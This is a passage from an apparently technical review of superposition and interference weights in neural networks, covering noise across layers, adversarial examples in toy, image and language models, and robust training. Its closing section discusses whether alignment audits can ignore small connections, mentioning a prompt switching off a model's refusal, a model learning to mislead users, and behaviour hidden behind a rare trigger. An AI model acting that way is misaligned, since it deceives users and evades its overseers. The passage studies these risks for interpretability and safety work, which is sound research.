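The match with 1/*m* is suggestive, but wider models in these families usually also have more layers. The paper acknowledges that some of the improvement must come from better processing in those layers, and the fit cannot separate this from the effect of width. The exponent in the toy networks also rose above 1 when a few features were much more frequent than the rest. Shi and colleagues add that overlaps measured in the output matrix do not show what causes the loss in the rest of the network.

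Interference could explain much of the improvement with width without contradicting the result from the one-layer transformer. Liu and colleagues compared networks that had adapted to different widths during training, while the removal experiment changed a network of fixed width. The overlaps can substantially reduce a model's performance even when most individual connections have almost no effect.

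### Noise that passes through several layers

A deeper network could be more sensitive to small connections, because the errors of one layer become part of the next layer's input. The one-layer transformer cannot show how these errors build up across layers.

Thresholds can stop small errors from spreading. For a feature that should be either 0 or 1, two ReLUs are enough:

cleaned value = ReLU(2*x* − 0.5) − ReLU(2*x* − 1.5)

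This step turns any value below 0.25 into 0 and any value above 0.75 into 1. A readout of 0.4 lies between these cutoffs and only falls to 0.3, but repeating the step would give 0.1 and then 0 if no new noise arrived. The method works only for features with a few allowed values. For a quantity such as an angle or a price, a threshold cannot separate an error of 0.1 from a real difference of 0.1.

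The method also fails if too many errors get past the threshold. In the earlier table, a threshold of 0.5 let through 687 false positives. If the network passed them on at full strength, the next layer would have 787 active features instead of 100, and the cross-talk would rise from 0.16 to 0.44. About 127,000 inactive features would then exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the network would gain about four false features and lose about three real ones, so the noise in the next layer would barely change.

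*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that networks can compute many on/off features despite this noise. Its main example detects every pair of active features. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it stays off unless at least two features in its subset are active. The average of the neurons that read both *A* and *B* shows whether both are active. Suppose there are 50 of these neurons and two of them also read *C*. If *A* and *B* are active, all 50 respond and the average is at least 1. If only *A* and *C* are active, two respond and the average is 0.04.

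For a fixed number of active features, the error of this design shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*. Hänni and colleagues then add layers used only to reduce errors. With these layers, a network of width *m* can run circuits with about *m*^1.5 features at each step, and the number of steps can be any polynomial in *m*. A network of width 4,096 could handle about 262,000 features per step, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. At most *k* features may be active at any step, and *k* must be much smaller than *m*.

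*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, computing *n* features takes at least about √(*n* log *n*) neurons and *n* log *n* parameters. The number of features a network can compute therefore grows at most roughly as the square of its width. Storing *n* features can take as few as log *n* neurons, so the number a network can store grows exponentially with width.

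*Circuits in Superposition 2* explains where the extra noise comes from when a network has several layers. The analysis fits many small, independent circuits into one network of width *m*, with only a few circuits in use on any input. Let *n* be the total number of neurons in the small circuits, and *k* the number in the circuits currently in use. Ignoring constant factors, the typical error in the first layer is √(*k*/*m*), as before. In the second layer, the error of the circuits in use is

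√(*kn*) / *m*

This error is larger by a factor of √(*n*/*m*), so it now depends on the total number of circuits. With *k* = 100 and *m* = 4,096, the error is about 0.24 for *n* = 10,000, but 2.4 for *n* = 1,000,000, which is more than twice the signal.

The extra noise arises because a circuit's weights remain in the network even when the circuit is inactive. Active circuits leak some signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. The inactive circuits' weights carry this signal into the next layer, where it returns to the active circuits as noise from many sources.

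If the inactive circuits have thresholds that block small inputs, most of the noise stops there. Some still gets through the neurons that active circuits are using, because those neurons must also pass the real signal. The typical error then grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Without thresholds, the error would multiply by about √(*n*/*m*) at every layer, which is about 16 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The number of circuits that fit grows roughly with the square of the network's width and falls with the square of the number of circuits in use at once.

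The researchers later tested a version of this design in a hand-built network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons each. Each circuit had to rotate a pair of numbers by a fixed angle at every layer if an on/off signal was on. With one circuit in use, all 557 did better than a constant guess for the first two rotations. With three in use, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. The noise had switched on neurons that should have been off, and these let in more noise, so the errors grew faster than the formula predicted. At this width, the formula works only up to about 250 circuits, few enough for each to have its own four neurons.

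Trained networks may use other solutions. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a small network that learned to detect pairs of active features. Every neuron contributed to every output, whereas in the design of Hänni and colleagues only a few neurons contribute to detecting each pair.

The number of layers may explain this apparent conflict. A network with a single computing layer has no noise from earlier layers to filter out. In preliminary experiments reported in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer networks also spread their circuits over many neurons. When the researcher added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer, each circuit used fewer neurons.

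Large language models work well with dozens of layers, so this noise must stay small on ordinary text. This may be because they compute far fewer independent things than they store. For example, a model can use much of the same machinery for "the Eiffel Tower is in" and "the capital of France is", because both lead to "Paris". Very early results from decomposing models such as GPT-2 small suggest that these models rarely have more separate circuit pieces than neurons in a layer. If larger models are similar, the *n* in the noise formula is much smaller than the number of features in a dictionary, and little noise builds up.

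Deep models may instead filter the noise with thresholds. A weak negative connection may then help keep an inactive feature below its threshold, even if removing that connection alone makes no difference. Deleting many such connections at once could switch on features that should be off, and the resulting noise would pass to every later layer. If so, removing the weakest 70% of connections could raise a deep model's loss by far more than the 0.011 nats measured with one layer.

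## Adding up the small connections on unusual and adversarial inputs

On ordinary text, small connections do little harm because many of their contributions cancel and training corrects the errors that matter. Neither the cancellation nor the correction is guaranteed on other inputs. An unusual input can activate features that never occur together in the training data, and someone looking for a failure can choose an input on which many small contributions have the same sign.

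### Why the average says little about the worst case

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that training puts little pressure on weights whose effects barely reach the output. Those effects could be larger on text unlike the training data. For example, the tiny transformer's weight from "IN" to "utions" could change the prediction wherever the paths that oppose it were weaker. The paper's measurements all come from one corpus of English and code, so deleting 70% of the connections is known to do little harm only on text of that kind.

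If an input is merely unusual, there is no particular reason for the contributions to agree in sign. Activating 400 features at strength 1 instead of 100, in 4,096 dimensions, would double the typical cross-talk from 0.16 to 0.31. A deliberately chosen input could cause much more cross-talk. Suppose someone could raise 10,000 inactive features by 0.01 each. Each one would change a given readout by about 0.00016. If the signs were random, the total would be about 0.016, which is negligible. If all 10,000 features had positive overlaps with the target, the total would be 1.56, more than the normal readout of a fully active feature. In a dictionary of a million features, about 500,000 overlap positively with any given one, far more than the 10,000 needed.

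The 10,000 small changes have a combined length of 1, the same as switching one feature fully on. If every feature had its own dimension, a change of that length could raise a readout by at most 1. With superposition, the maximum is about √(*n*/2*m*), or 11 in this example. That is an upper limit because people can change only pixels or words, not feature values directly, and the earlier layers determine which features respond. Thresholds in those layers may also remove activations as small as 0.01. But Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere again.

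### Attacks on toy networks

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a network err) more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explained adversarial examples in practice, because compelling theories that did not involve it already existed.

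Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a more powerful attack on 30 networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied how often features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and more superposition generally led to larger errors when the researchers changed the inputs by a tenth of their average length. Networks that stored features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than this trend predicted. Gorton and Lewis leave the reason open, but the ReLU may explain it, because raising one feature in an opposite pair can lower the other's readout but cannot switch the other on.

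In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a classification task in which the input contains evidence for each of *n* classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress this evidence into *m* dimensions before classifying the input. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check that a changed input still belonged to its original class.

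They calculated which small change should do the most damage, given the overlaps between the class directions. The changes found by a standard search matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence by itself because the network is linear and the search follows the slope of its scores, so it should find roughly this direction whether or not the classes overlap.

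The controls are more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With more classes than dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
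| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Suppose two classes in a plane have directions at right angles, and a third lies halfway between them. The third overlaps equally with both, so evidence for it does not help change the prediction from the first class to the second. If the third direction instead lies halfway between the first and the opposite of the second, evidence for it affects the choice between the first two classes more than evidence for either of them does. Both arrangements put three classes in two dimensions, so the number of features per dimension does not distinguish them.

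### Robust training in toy networks

If interference makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given feature frequency, these networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained networks. In the pair they examined in detail, the average unwanted entry in the overlap table was half as large in the robust network. Many of the robust networks were also less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

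Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that robust training makes a network stop representing features that an attack can easily overwrite, and that the remaining features then interfere less. To test this, Elimadi gave 30 of the 100 features an amplitude of 6.0 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. Robust training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, ordinary training dropped none.

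The design made this result likely. The attack's size was set to a tenth of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. Calculating roughly from the published settings, the attack's size was about 0.9 to 1.3, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack could completely erase or invent a weak feature's value. The experiment shows that robust training can reduce interference by discarding fragile features, but it doesn't show that this is the main mechanism when features differ less in strength.

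Elimadi also trained networks on features of equal amplitude. Robust training still dropped more of them than ordinary training, so this effect does not require a built-in difference in strength. The dropped features seemed to have more harmful overlaps than the kept ones. However, a dropped feature's vector has almost zero length, so its direction after rescaling may not be meaningful.

When these networks gain robustness by dropping features, they lose those features on ordinary inputs too. A sparser table in a robust model could therefore reflect lost features as well as less noise.

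### Image classifiers

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because nobody knows their full set of features. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the classes as features, since the final layer has one direction for each. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer before the final one. They then attacked the models. For each class other than the original and the wrong answer, they compared how much the attack pushed the image towards that class with the push they predicted from the overlaps in the final layer.

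On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because in two dimensions almost any movement towards one class changes the scores of all the others. The pattern also appeared in models without an explicit narrow layer. As stronger penalties on the weights reduced the number of dimensions that the activations mainly used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

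Interference may shape these attacks without being what makes them possible. The researchers compared accuracy on ordinary images, on images with common defects such as blur, and under attack:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Ordinary images | Common defects | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

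Stevinson and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is not just a general effect of reduced capacity, because only accuracy under attack stayed flat. But the same figures count against interference in the final layer as the main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average size of the overlaps between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only about two points. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

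The effect of robust training is also less clear in image classifiers than in toy networks. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that had been through different amounts of robust training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models' activations more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. But the activations of robust models may vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much their features overlap.

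Attacked images also activated more features. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a weaker one raised it only to 128. We would expect this if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but a dictionary that fits ordinary images well may also need more features to describe any unfamiliar activation vector.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got a different result with another measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculated each dictionary feature's share of the total activation and used entropy to convert the shares into an effective number of features. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

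Robust training sometimes raised the number of effective features and sometimes lowered it. In small networks, the number as much as doubled when the task had two classes and fell by up to 60% when it had ten. Networks with more capacity were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers ended up with up to four times as many.

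These results contradict the idea that robust training always reduces the number of features. Robust training could still reduce interference, because the effective number of features doesn't measure overlap. Four equally active features count as 4 whether they are at right angles or almost parallel. Robust training clearly reduces interference in the toy networks, but nobody has yet measured directly whether it does so in image classifiers.

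### Language models and interference that transfers

Stevinson and colleagues trained each version of their toy networks several times with different random seeds, then tested whether an input chosen to exploit interference in one network also worked on another. Such attacks should rarely transfer if interference is purely accidental. Only 5% transferred when the inputs were independent, but 33% did when the inputs were correlated in pairs. When the correlations linked all the classes in a cycle, the networks arranged their directions almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred.

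The image classifiers also had similar overlap tables across seeds, apparently because the same classes were hard to distinguish in every run. When the researchers started from a model that already classified almost every image correctly, the order of the classes in the narrow layer became random again.

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for shared interference in language models and found pairs of dictionary features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small whose directions overlapped although their descriptions were unrelated in meaning. Strengthening one feature in a pair moved the model's predictions towards words associated with the other, and the effect generally grew with the overlap. This is expected from the geometry, since moving the activation vector along one direction also moves it along any direction that overlaps with the first.

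The researchers also tested larger Llama and Gemma models, with more surprising results. They took pairs of features that interfered in both small models, added text associated with one feature to the larger models' prompts, and checked whether words associated with the other feature were among the 30 most likely next tokens. Across three kinds of word and three larger models, the success rate was 0.3 to 6 percentage points higher than with random text. The largest gain, from 42.2% to 48.2%, was for science words in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

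This is weak evidence of some transfer. Several other kinds of word showed no clear effect. In two of the nine comparisons, features with weaker overlaps worked better than features with stronger ones. For science words in Pythia-70M itself, text from strongly overlapping features did worse than random text, at 23.1% against 28.6%.

Some of the shared pairs may be related after all. Gong and colleagues had two language models judge 459,229 of them, and at least one judge found a plausible indirect association in 27.7%. In a separate test, a judge compared strongly overlapping pairs with weakly overlapping ones whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It chose the strongly overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For example, the researchers suggest that a link between Beethoven and frustration might come from texts about his deafness.

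The judged pairs also had overlaps above 0.4. For random directions in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, that is about nine standard deviations from zero, so crowding alone would not produce overlaps this large. The pairs are therefore evidence about the overlaps that training creates, but they show very little about the many small ones in the interference floor.

Whether interference is specific to a seed depends on its source. Interference weights differed between runs in the toy comparison, but that comparison used independent features, the case in which Stevinson and colleagues also found almost no transfer. Correlated data can produce the same interference in every model, so a connection is not necessarily useful just because it is the same in two training runs, though one that differs between them is still suspect.

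### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Small contributions can add up without any superposition. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of networks. For example, a single feature might read all 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, with weights that are equal in size and form a vector of length one. Moving every number up or down by 0.008 at random typically changes the readout by 0.008. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the readout rises by 0.44. This is the same addition as before, but over pixels instead of interfering features. Stevinson and colleagues regard their account as a refinement of Goodfellow's, in which the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

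In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation, that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that a small change can destroy. They altered images to make a network choose a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could also explain this result, because the alterations might activate interfering combinations of useful circuits. Elimadi's mechanism combines the two accounts, since dropping fragile features also reduces interference.

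These accounts disagree about which connections make networks vulnerable. If networks are vulnerable because they use fragile patterns, the attack works through functional connections, and deleting the interference weights would not stop it. Deleting them should help if interference is the cause. None of these studies tried this, though it would be feasible in the tiny transformer, where researchers can already edit the virtual weights one by one. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks generally, or whether vulnerability requires it.

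### Whether safety work can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think that people checking a model's alignment can probably ignore interference weights, because these weights are essentially noise and raise the loss, or at least don't lower it. If a model learned to mislead its users because training rewarded it for doing so, the connections behind that behaviour helped the model during training, so they are not interference. An analyst who read only the functional connections could still find the behaviour. Olah and colleagues add that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny", and suggest a weaker version in which interference weights matter, but much less than real ones.

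The argument against ignoring small connections is that anyone who wants to guarantee that a model will never do a certain thing has to consider every input it could receive, including those that activate normally unused connections. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether training favoured them. If a prompt switches off a model's refusal to help with something dangerous, the harm is the same whether the cause was a learned exception or an accidental sum of small overlaps.

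Even without an attacker, rare false activations become likely with enough use. In the earlier example with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, a particular inactive feature would cross a threshold of 0.7 on about four tokens in a million if the overlaps behaved randomly. Over a billion tokens, that is about 4,000 false activations. Most would have no noticeable effect for a user, because one false activation on one token rarely determines what a model does. They can be ignored when asking what the model has learned, but they matter when estimating how often it fails.

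The two positions are therefore compatible for many purposes, and what one can leave out depends on the inputs that a claim has to cover:

| Inputs | What keeps interference small | When an analysis can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the training data | Training and cancellation | When removing the connections together barely changes the loss |
| Unusual, but not chosen to cause errors | Mainly cancellation | When describing what the model has learned, but not when estimating rare failures |
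| Chosen to cause errors | Limits on what an attacker can change | Not when the claim is that no input will cause a failure |

Even for the narrower claim about what a model has learned, the argument of Olah and colleagues applies to connections that training did not favour, whereas an analyst only knows which connections had little effect on a sample of text. A model could have learned a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs once in a billion tokens and a connection then lowers the loss by 5 nats, its average helpfulness is 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats. That is below the average share of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in the tiny transformer, and a random sample of a billion tokens would have a 37% chance of not containing the trigger at all. An analyst relying on these measurements would ignore the connection even though it is functional. An alignment check is meant to find hidden behaviour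 of this kind, so it needs inputs designed to provoke that behaviour as well as ordinary text.
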